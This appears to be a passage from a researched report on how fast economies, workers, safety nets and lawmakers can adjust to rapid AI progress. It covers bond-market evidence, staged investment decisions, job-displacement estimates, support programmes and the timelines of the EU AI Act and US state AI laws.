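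*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compares interest rates with growth to support the theory. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to precede high growth. The results were similar for many more bonds, whose real rates the paper estimated using inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth, and a moderate chance of it would be much harder to detect in bond returns. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, people will be so rich that a bond's repayment is worth almost nothing to them, or that nobody will be alive to receive it. They should then pay about 10% less for a bond that repays everything after 30 years, which raises its annual return by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.3 points.

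The 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% during 2022. If investors had seen a 50% chance, the rate without AI would have been about −1.6%, which is hard to believe. But if they had seen a 10% chance, the effect on the rate could have gone unnoticed, especially since the formula gives 3% for ordinary growth, which already doesn't match the actual rate.

The 10-year real rate has since risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.4% in July 2026, according to Costa's *Macro Update* (2026), an investor's newsletter. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets may finally be reacting to plans for AI spending. Such a reaction would not show that investors expect explosive growth, because borrowing to build data centres can raise rates by itself.

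Many estimates of r*, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether news about AI explains the rise. Their four estimates of r* fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, leaving most of it unexplained.

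*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a move in the same direction around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. In the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect less growth, or think extinction or extreme abundance less likely.

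Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- People who own shares may gain from AI while people who hold safe bonds expect to lose income. The second group then saves more and pushes rates down, even if the economy as a whole grows faster.
- AI may enrich people who are already wealthy and who save a larger share of what they receive.
- In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against a US default.
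- Companies may postpone investments they can't undo when they expect better technology, and so borrow less for now.

The first explanation weakens a reply in Chow and colleagues' essay. They expected unequal gains to matter little, because the wealthy have the most influence on prices and would want to save less as they got richer. Andrews and Farboodi cite a finding from Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The benefits of downloadable models may spread more widely, so the finding is tentative evidence that the distribution of gains does matter.

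Even in theory, AI progress could push interest rates up or down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the wealthier a household is when transformative AI arrives, the more AI labour it will control. In this model, competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before transformative AI arrives. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI progress lowers rates because the gains go to people who invest in risky assets.

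Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth may bring more of the goods people already have, or it may bring new ones. Someone who expects a drug that adds 20 healthy years of life may save for it even though they also expect to be richer, so growth that brings new goods like this need not raise interest rates much.

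Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors in 2022 were not confident of explosive growth within a few decades, but they are a poor basis for assigning it a particular probability. Changes in rates since then are hard to attribute to AI.

Long-term planners still have to respond to interest rates. At 3% interest, a pension fund needs about $31,000 today to pay someone $100,000 in 40 years. At 4%, it needs about $21,000. A fund that assumes 4% instead of 3% because it expects an AI boom would set aside a third less, and would be short of money if the boom never came.

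### Commit, wait or build in stages?

Averaging the forecasts is a poor substitute for estimating how likely each one is. If the two paths from the start of the degree are equally likely, the average growth over four years is about 5,000-fold, which neither forecast predicts. Working out how each choice would turn out on each path is usually more useful.

Imagine a utility that can build a power line for $100 million to an area where companies may put data centres. If demand for AI grows fast, the line will earn $220 million. If demand grows slowly, it will earn $40 million. The utility will know which in two years, and it has three choices:

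- It can commit now.
- It can wait two years and build only if demand is growing fast. The line then opens later and earns $170 million.
- It can build in stages. It spends $15 million on land and permits now, and another $90 million on construction only if demand is growing fast. The line opens sooner than if the utility had simply waited, and earns $200 million.

The table shows the profit or loss in millions of dollars.

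| Choice | Fast growth | Slow growth | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | +120 | −60 | +30 |
| Wait | +70 | 0 | +35 |
| Build in stages | +95 | −15 | +40 |

If fast growth is as likely as not, building in stages is best, even though the line costs $5 million more in total. The $15 million buys an option, which is the right to build quickly later without the obligation to build. The utility doesn't need a precise probability, because stages remain the best choice whenever the chance of fast growth is between about 38% and 64%. It should commit if the chance is higher and wait if it is lower.

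An option is worth paying for only if the utility will know more when it has to decide. After one year, the two paths for AI capability are about threefold apart, a gap that may be too small to detect given METR's error bars. After two years they are ninefold apart, which is detectable even if the estimates are off by a factor of two in either direction. Electricity demand also depends on adoption and chip efficiency, so the utility would have to watch orders from data centres as well as test results.

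The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related conclusion about AI by studying a technology that may cause a disaster and that people can't abandon once they have adopted it. In Chow and colleagues' summary, people should adopt such a technology gradually and see how it turns out.

### Plans that do tolerably well in every case

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on even a rough probability. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change it or choose another. They want a plan that does tolerably well across those futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

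One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between what a plan earns and what the best plan would have earned in the same future. If the utility commits now and demand grows slowly, its regret is $60 million, because waiting would have cost nothing. If it waits and demand grows fast, its regret is $50 million. If it commits in stages, its regret is at most $25 million, which makes this the most robust of the three choices, whatever the odds of fast growth.

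This result depends on which futures the analyst includes. The analyst might add one with explosive demand, in which committing now earns $400 million, stages earn $200 million and waiting earns $50 million. The largest possible regret is then $200 million for stages and still $60 million for committing now. This one extreme scenario reverses the advice, even if it is very unlikely. The utility needs to know which scenario determines the result and whether it is plausible enough to justify the cost.

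Governments can test their policies in the same way. An AI researcher writing in Daily Maverick in November 2026 asked why so many plans seem to assume "we have decades", and urged South Africa to test its economic and social policies against scenarios much more disruptive than its current plans for adopting AI. He accepted that the fast forecasts may be wrong. A budget office can still calculate how its tax revenue would change if they came true.

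### When waiting can't be undone

Waiting keeps options open only if they will still be there later. If another company buys the only suitable land for the power line during the two years, waiting earns nothing, even if demand grows fast. That risk makes buying the land now more valuable, because buying is the only way to keep the choice of building the line later.

Some political options may also be available only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if countries are to share power after very capable AI arrives, they must agree to it beforehand, because a country that is clearly ahead has less reason to agree. They also think people must improve slow institutions before rapid change begins, since those institutions would otherwise have to reform themselves while responding to that change.

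When a project takes many years to build, waiting for better forecasts can make it too late. Suppose a country takes ten years to build something it will need once AI reaches a certain level, and forecasts place that moment between three and 12 years away. If the country starts now, it will be ready in time only if AI takes at least ten years to reach that level. If it first waits three years for better forecasts, it will finish in year 13, after even the latest forecast date.

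In that position, the best investment may be one that shortens the lead time. SunZia's developers took 17 years to get from a proposal to the start of construction. A utility that already has land, permits and designs can skip most of that wait, and getting them usually costs far less than building the line.

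## How quickly can workers, employers and safety nets adjust?

An economy can lose many jobs without much hardship if it loses them slowly. Suppose 3% of an occupation's original workforce retires or changes careers every year. Employers could then cut the occupation by 30% over ten years without layoffs by hiring nobody. To make the same cut in two years, they would have to lay off 24% of the original workforce, because only 6% would have left by then. Even the slow cut would harm young people, who would find no openings in the occupation for ten years.

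### Ten million jobs, over ten years or over two

Every two years, the US government surveys displaced workers, people who have lost jobs because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), there were 7.4 million of them from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.5 million a year. By January 2026, 5 million of them (67.6%) had new work, or about 1.7 million for each year of job losses.

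Suppose AI eliminates 10 million jobs, about 6% of all jobs in the US. Over ten years, this would add a million displaced workers a year to the usual 2.5 million. Over two years, it would add 5 million a year, tripling the annual total to 7.5 million.

If d people lose their jobs each year and take w years on average to find another, the number out of work after t years is

N = d × w × (1 − e^(−t/w))

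as long as their chances of finding work stay the same. The survey figures imply that w is about one year, though people who retire or never return to work pull this average up. The table also includes a less favourable case, in which employers can take on only a million more displaced workers a year than they do now. That would already be an increase of about 60%.

| Ten million extra job losses | Over ten years | Over two years |
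|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers per year, including the usual 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Extra people out of work at the peak, if chances of finding work stay the same | 1 million | 4.3 million |
| Extra people out of work at the peak, if employers can absorb only a million more a year | 1 million | 8.1 million |
| Peak unemployment rate | 4.7% | 6.6% or 8.8% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 7 million people, or 4.1% of the labor force, were unemployed in August. The unemployment rates start from that 4.1% and are based on the assumption that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another.

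If people's chances of finding work don't change, the speed of job losses affects only how many are out of work at once. Each of the ten million people who lose their jobs still waits about a year for work, so together they lose about ten million years of work whether the jobs go quickly or slowly. If employers can hire only a limited number at a time, faster job losses also increase the total loss. After two years of rapid job losses, it would take another seven years for the extra unemployment to fall back to a million, and people would lose about 41 million years of work, roughly four times as much as if their chances of finding work had stayed the same.

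Whether American employers can absorb an extra million people a year probably depends more on job growth than on total hiring. Employers hired 5.3 million people in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), but 5.4 million people left jobs in the same month, so most of those hires replaced someone. The total number of jobs grew by only 162,000 in August, or 1.9 million a year at that pace, and new graduates and immigrants need some of those jobs.

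The recession of 2007–2009 shows what can happen when many people look for work at once. In those three years, 6.9 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and only 49% of them had work in January 2010. From 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million people lost such jobs, and 66% of them had work by January 2026. A recession reduces hiring almost everywhere, which AI might not do, so this comparison may exaggerate how much harder finding a job would become.

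### What earlier job losses cost

Finding a new job usually doesn't restore a person's old income. A 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had been with their employers for at least six years and lost their jobs as those employers shrank. More than five years later, these workers were still earning about 25% less than expected. Among long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs in 2023–2025 and had found new ones, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier.

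The loss also depends on how many other people are out of work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, but 2.8 years if it was above 8%. In the table, unemployment peaks below 6% when the job losses take ten years, and above 8% when they take two years and employers can absorb few extra people. A worker could therefore lose twice as much in earnings from the same layoff just because many other jobs disappeared at the same time.

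Job losses that look small nationally can do lasting local damage. After China joined the world trading system, American factories faced a surge of cheap imports. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries competed with these imports to areas whose industries did not. In later work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that the imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 200,000 a year, less than a tenth of the number of Americans who now lose their jobs in an ordinary year. Yet in the affected areas, the share of people with jobs was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the surge levelled off.

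In a 2025 study, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues found that the number of jobs in these areas eventually recovered. But young people and immigrants took most of the new jobs, largely in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into those industries, and people became less likely to leave the area. A national calculation like the one in the table can't show this kind of damage.

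Retraining helped some of the people who lost factory jobs, but slowly. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of training and other employment programmes. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment at first, but a more positive effect two to three years after people completed them. In a 2005 study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women, well short of the 25% that the Pennsylvania workers had lost.

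Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that paid to retrain workers hurt by imports. Participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar non-participants, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. Their new skills lost their value within a decade even without rapid progress in AI. Someone who takes a two-year course and benefits two years after finishing has waited four years, long enough for AI's time horizon to double 7 to 13 times.

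### Where the comparison with AI fails

In some ways, AI should be easier to adjust to than imports from China. Office workers are less concentrated in single-industry towns than factory workers, and many have degrees and savings. AI may also help people learn new skills faster than a classroom course would. If AI makes the economy much richer and governments can tax the gains, they could afford more generous support.

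Imports from China threatened mainly manufacturing, so a former factory worker could look for work in a hospital or warehouse, where Chinese factories didn't compete. AI, however, could improve at the new occupation while someone is still training for it. An accounts clerk who retrains as a paralegal may find that employers need fewer paralegals by the time the course ends. Imports from China also stopped surging around 2010, after which people knew roughly which industries would survive, whereas nobody knows when progress in AI will slow down.

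Earlier economic shocks are a better guide to how losing a job affects a person than to how many jobs AI will eliminate. They also show how long support takes to help workers, and AI would have to greatly change how workers are trained to make those delays much shorter.

### What payroll records show about young workers

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

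They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

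The 19% is the gap that has opened between young people's employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs, not the share of young people who have lost work. Out of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of jobs. By June 2026, those groups had about six fewer young workers and the other groups had about four more, so total employment at that age had fallen by two. If some young people took less exposed jobs because they couldn't get exposed ones, the gap counts them twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Young workers still fell behind older ones, because employment grew in every older age group, by up to 11%.

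Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not lay more of them off. This matters for the safety net because people who weren't hired haven't lost a job, so the survey of displaced workers doesn't count them. The effect was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment showed no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI played a part.

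The evidence weakens when the comparison takes education into account. Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces the gap to 9 points, or to 6 points in a slightly different sample, where it could be due to chance. Highly exposed jobs usually require a degree, so something else that hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. But AI might itself be the reason employers want fewer graduates, and then the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect.

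The gap is also much smaller in the government's American Community Survey, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

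### AI or remote work?

The jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have therefore blamed AI for a drop in junior hiring that was caused by remote work. Junior staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder when nobody is in the office, so a firm that moves to remote work has less reason to hire beginners.

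Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, the junior share of new hires fell about five percentage points more in occupations with well above average exposure to either one than in those with well below average exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors.

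The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Harvard economist David Deming notes in forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in how long graduates took to find a first job, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. A New York Fed analysis, reported in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), linked the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, not AI.

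However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their payroll results using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They accept that exposed jobs were declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT, but think this was a return to normal after a pandemic boom. By November 2022 exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, and then they kept falling.

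One team counted young employees, while the other measured the share of new hires going to juniors. That share can fall when firms hire more senior people, even if they hire as many juniors as before. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that *The Broken Ladder* measures remote work only indirectly and AI use even less well. Remote work may explain much of the early decline and AI more of the later decline, but no published study can yet divide the 19% between them. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing as AI improves, including in on-site jobs.

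Other evidence points to a small overall effect. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses data on all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026 and finds that employment grew 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) links AI exposure to falling employment in the US only among younger workers, and finds at most a slight effect on total unemployment. According to EPI's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen for young Americans both with and without degrees, which makes AI a less likely cause. The writer Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion that the share of young graduates with jobs is about the same as before ChatGPT.

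### How soon would anyone notice?

A change limited to beginners is hard to see in national employment totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in highly exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in that group is only about 1% of total employment, spread over three and a half years, and ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide it.

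The official survey of displaced workers is also slow. Someone who lost a job in February 2026 will first appear in the January 2028 survey, and the government will publish the results that August if it keeps to its usual schedule. AI's time horizon could double four to eight times in those 30 months. Payroll records are much faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their June figures in August and now update the main results every month.

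A collapse in hiring would show up in payroll data within a few months, but establishing its cause could take years. Researchers still disagree about what caused a decline in hiring that began in 2022. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped workers only after the government had confirmed that trade contributed to their job losses. Under a similar programme for AI, workers could wait years for help while the cause was disputed. They can claim unemployment insurance without showing that a particular technology replaced them.

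The exposure ratings are also a few years old. They describe which tasks a language model from GPT-4's generation could help with, and newer agents can do more. If agents began to replace people in jobs rated as less exposed, employment could fall in both the more and less exposed groups without widening the gap between them.

So far, jobs have responded much more gradually than test scores. The shortfall for young workers grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same eleven months, a time horizon that doubled every 4.3 months would have grown about sixfold. The slower change in jobs is reassuring about the recent past, but four points a year is a poor forecast because firms can be slow to adopt AI and then do so all at once.

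### What officials did in RAND's games

To explore how institutions would cope with a much faster change, RAND ran 26 games for *Infinite Potential* between April 2025 and May 2026. In each, usually 10 to 16 people spent two hours responding to an imagined crisis caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The players included former government officials, business and civil-society leaders, and AI policy experts from the US, Europe and Asia. Some games dealt with an economic crisis, and others with its effects on business and civil society.

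Players in almost every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment systems or job programmes could respond. They also worried that if companies produced more with fewer employees, income-tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time, agreeing on emergency spending in advance, and testing ideas such as shorter working weeks and a universal basic income before a crisis.

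A rough calculation suggests that the government loses tax revenue when AI replaces a worker, but the amount depends heavily on where the money goes. Someone who earns $80,000 might pay about $9,000 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together pay about $12,000 in payroll taxes. If AI replaces this person at no cost, the employer saves about $86,000. A 21% tax on that as profit brings in $18,000, so the government loses only about $3,000 of its $21,000. It loses more if the company spends the savings on deductible investments or reports the profit abroad. The government may also owe the worker about $12,500 in unemployment benefits, so in the first year the extra spending could easily exceed the lost revenue.

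The games are weak evidence about what will happen. The scenarios assumed a crisis, so they can't show how likely one is, and players' claims about what would overwhelm the system were opinions that no data in the game could contradict. RAND also used an AI tool to combine the notes before people reviewed the result, which may have obscured disagreements. But the games show which tools experienced officials looked for and could not find. Their complaint that support arrives slowly also fits the evidence on retraining.

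### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a short statement, *We Must Act Now*. Four economists organised it, including Brynjolfsson and METR's Tom Cunningham. The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), but 15 according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). Reuters also reported that OpenAI's finance chief and an Anthropic co-founder had signed.

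The statement's signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. It could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They call for research on these effects and for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". Anton Korinek, another of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

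The statement proposes no particular policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support to this vagueness. Smith refused to sign, partly because he didn't want to lend his name to whatever proposals might follow. He also thinks that nobody can steer AI towards helping workers, because inventors can't predict how businesses will use their inventions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but their numbers and salaries grew. Since AI hasn't destroyed many jobs so far, Smith suggests that doing nothing may be the best economic policy.

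The statement gives a government nothing to enact. It says only what AI "may" and "could" do, so its many signatures don't mean that economists expect mass unemployment. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

But Smith's case for doing nothing rests on what AI has done to jobs so far, and those effects could change faster than governments can build a response. His objection to steering also doesn't apply to better statistics or income support. A government doesn't have to predict which jobs AI will replace to make sure its unemployment offices can handle three times as many claims.

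### Which kind of support would arrive in time?

American unemployment insurance usually starts paying within about three weeks and lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. It requires no new law, so it would be the first support to reach most people who lost their jobs. But in spring 2020, weekly claims rose from about 200,000 to more than 6 million, and many people waited weeks or months for their money. Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. As a result, more than two-thirds of eligible workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

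Wage insurance replaces part of the wages people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in their new job. It covered half of their lost wages for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and that the wage insurance paid for itself. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. In Mint, the economists Glenn Hubbard and Luke Pardue call for bringing wage insurance back with looser eligibility rules. They also want more money for community colleges and a larger earned-income tax credit, which tops up low wages.

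Direct payments can reach almost everyone. In 2020 the US government sent its first pandemic payments about two weeks after the president signed the law, and by early June it had made about 160 million of them, worth $267 billion. It could do this because the tax office already had most people's details. But most of the money went to people who still had jobs. The same sum split among only the ten million displaced workers in the earlier example would have been almost $27,000 each.

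The table applies each kind of support to those ten million people. It assumes that unemployment benefits pay $480 a week for the full 26 weeks, that half of the workers take lower-paid jobs and receive the maximum wage insurance, and that each training place costs $10,000.

| Support | When it helps | Cost for ten million displaced workers | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | About three weeks after a claim, if offices can cope | $125 billion | People who never found a first job, or who are out of work for more than six months |
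| Wage insurance | Once someone starts a lower-paid job | $50 billion | People who can't find any job |
| Retraining | Often two or more years after the course ends | $100 billion, plus living costs | People whose new skills lose their value |
| Direct payments | About two weeks after a law passes | $267 billion for one round like that of 2020 | Few people, but one payment covers only a week or two of lost wages |

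Wage insurance is the cheapest option because it pays only people who are working again, so it suits an economy in which AI changes jobs without reducing their number. If there are too few jobs, it does nothing for people who can't find work, who need help most. Retraining can help when job losses are spread over ten years, but if they happen within two, most will have occurred before the first trainees benefit. Employers can shorten the delay by training people for vacancies they expect to have, as the telephone company AT&T did with its Workforce 2020 programme, but this only helps people who still have an employer.

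The young people in the payroll studies would get the least from existing support. As Frank and colleagues note, recent graduates may not qualify for unemployment benefits, and wage insurance can't help people who have no previous wage to replace. A 22-year-old who can't get a first job could receive a direct payment or enter a training programme, but would still lack the experience that employers increasingly ask for.

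## How long do laws and regulators take, and what happens to their rules meanwhile?

A government usually has to pass a law before it can pay a new kind of benefit or impose most limits on AI. Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars call the pacing problem. In July 2026 a United Nations panel found that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, 2026). People made similar complaints about factories and railways a century ago.

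### From factory accidents to AI

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a material change and society's adjustment to it. His main example was accidents at work. Ogburn had no accident figures for 1870, so he used a rate based on 1913 data to estimate that about 3,500 of the roughly 3.5 million American men in industry, transport and trade died at work that year. Injured workers had to sue, and they usually lost if the employer could show that they had accepted the risk or that a colleague had been careless. State laws that made compensation almost automatic took effect only from about 1911. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century. Other states followed the first ones quickly, and by 1922 all but six of the 48 had such a law.

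The length of a lag depends heavily on the starting date. Ogburn started counting between 1850 and 1870 because he judged that industry had by then grown large enough to need such laws. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked his idea as subjective, but that it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something.

With AI, too, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. The EU bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The lag is seven and a half years if counted from June 2019, when an app that did this to photos of women appeared, but 11 months if counted from January 2026, when such images made with the chatbot Grok caused an international outcry.

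Ogburn also argued that laws lag because the people who need a new law are often not the people who would pay for it, and because many state legislatures of his time met only every two years. The Texas legislature still does. It finished its regular session in June 2025 and won't begin the next one until January 2027, about five doublings later if AI's time horizon doubles every four months. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn expected new lags to appear as societies closed old ones.

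In 1980 David Collingridge, of Aston University, explained why lawmakers can't solve the problem just by acting earlier. While a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to regulate it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

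Faster progress makes early evidence less useful. If capability doubles every four months and researchers need two years to learn how a model affects its users, capability will have doubled six times by the time they have results. But how soon a technology becomes hard to change depends on how fast people adopt it. Since most firms adopt AI slowly, a government may still be able to change how banks or hospitals use it long after models can first do the work.

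Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that the gap between technology and the law was growing because technology was speeding up while the law was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were deadlocked, agencies were held up by their own procedures, and courts took years. For example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they feared it would destroy the Earth. The court refused to order an immediate halt, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years. Marchant warned that some technologies would be left with outdated rules and others with no rules at all.

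### Seven years of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its dates show how long each step takes. The table gives the number of doublings in METR's time horizon, assuming one every seven months until the end of 2023 and one every four months since then. The four-month figure is near the middle of the recent estimates. The last two rows are projections.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Doublings |
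|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | | |
| Parliament and member states agree on its content | 9 December 2023 | 32 | 4.5 |
| It enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 12 | 3 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 16 | 4 |
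| Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 8 | 2 |

The whole process will take more than seven years, or about 18 doublings. If the doubling time were about three months, METR's fastest estimate, there would have been eight doublings rather than six between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement. When the Commission proposed the law, the best language models could do tasks that take people a few seconds. By February 2026 they could do tasks that take people about 12 hours, and most of the Act still didn't apply.

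The EU's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write poems, screen job applicants or produce code. Member states drafted some rules for them in 2022, and Parliament added its own in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. In this case, slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to correct the law before they passed it. If the EU had finished in a year, the law would have left out the most important AI systems of the following years.

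The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates through an amending law, which was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EU laws normally take effect 20 days after publication, which would have been too late, so lawmakers shortened the wait to three days.

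The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to change the Act, after taking 39 months to create it. Changing dates is much easier than writing a new law, and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to finish. But companies could not be sure until weeks before the deadline whether they had to meet it. The amendment gave companies that weren't ready another 16 months, so those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

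Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can generally keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Fast progress should limit how long companies use this exemption, since few will want to sell an AI system that is several years old. But the exemption also gives a company some reason not to improve a product that still sells well.

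### Faster laws in American states

American states have introduced rules for the most advanced AI more quickly, partly because their rules require less. The table counts doublings from the date each law was signed, assuming one every four months.

| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 | 0.8 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 | 3 |
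| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 (audits) | at least 17 | at least 4 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | June 2024 | December 2027 | 42 | 10 |

California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The companies already had such plans, so they needed little time to comply. New York's law is similar, but took longer at almost every stage. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it in December, and developers have until January 2027 to comply. The whole process takes 22 months, or 5.5 doublings, and more than half of that comes after the signature.

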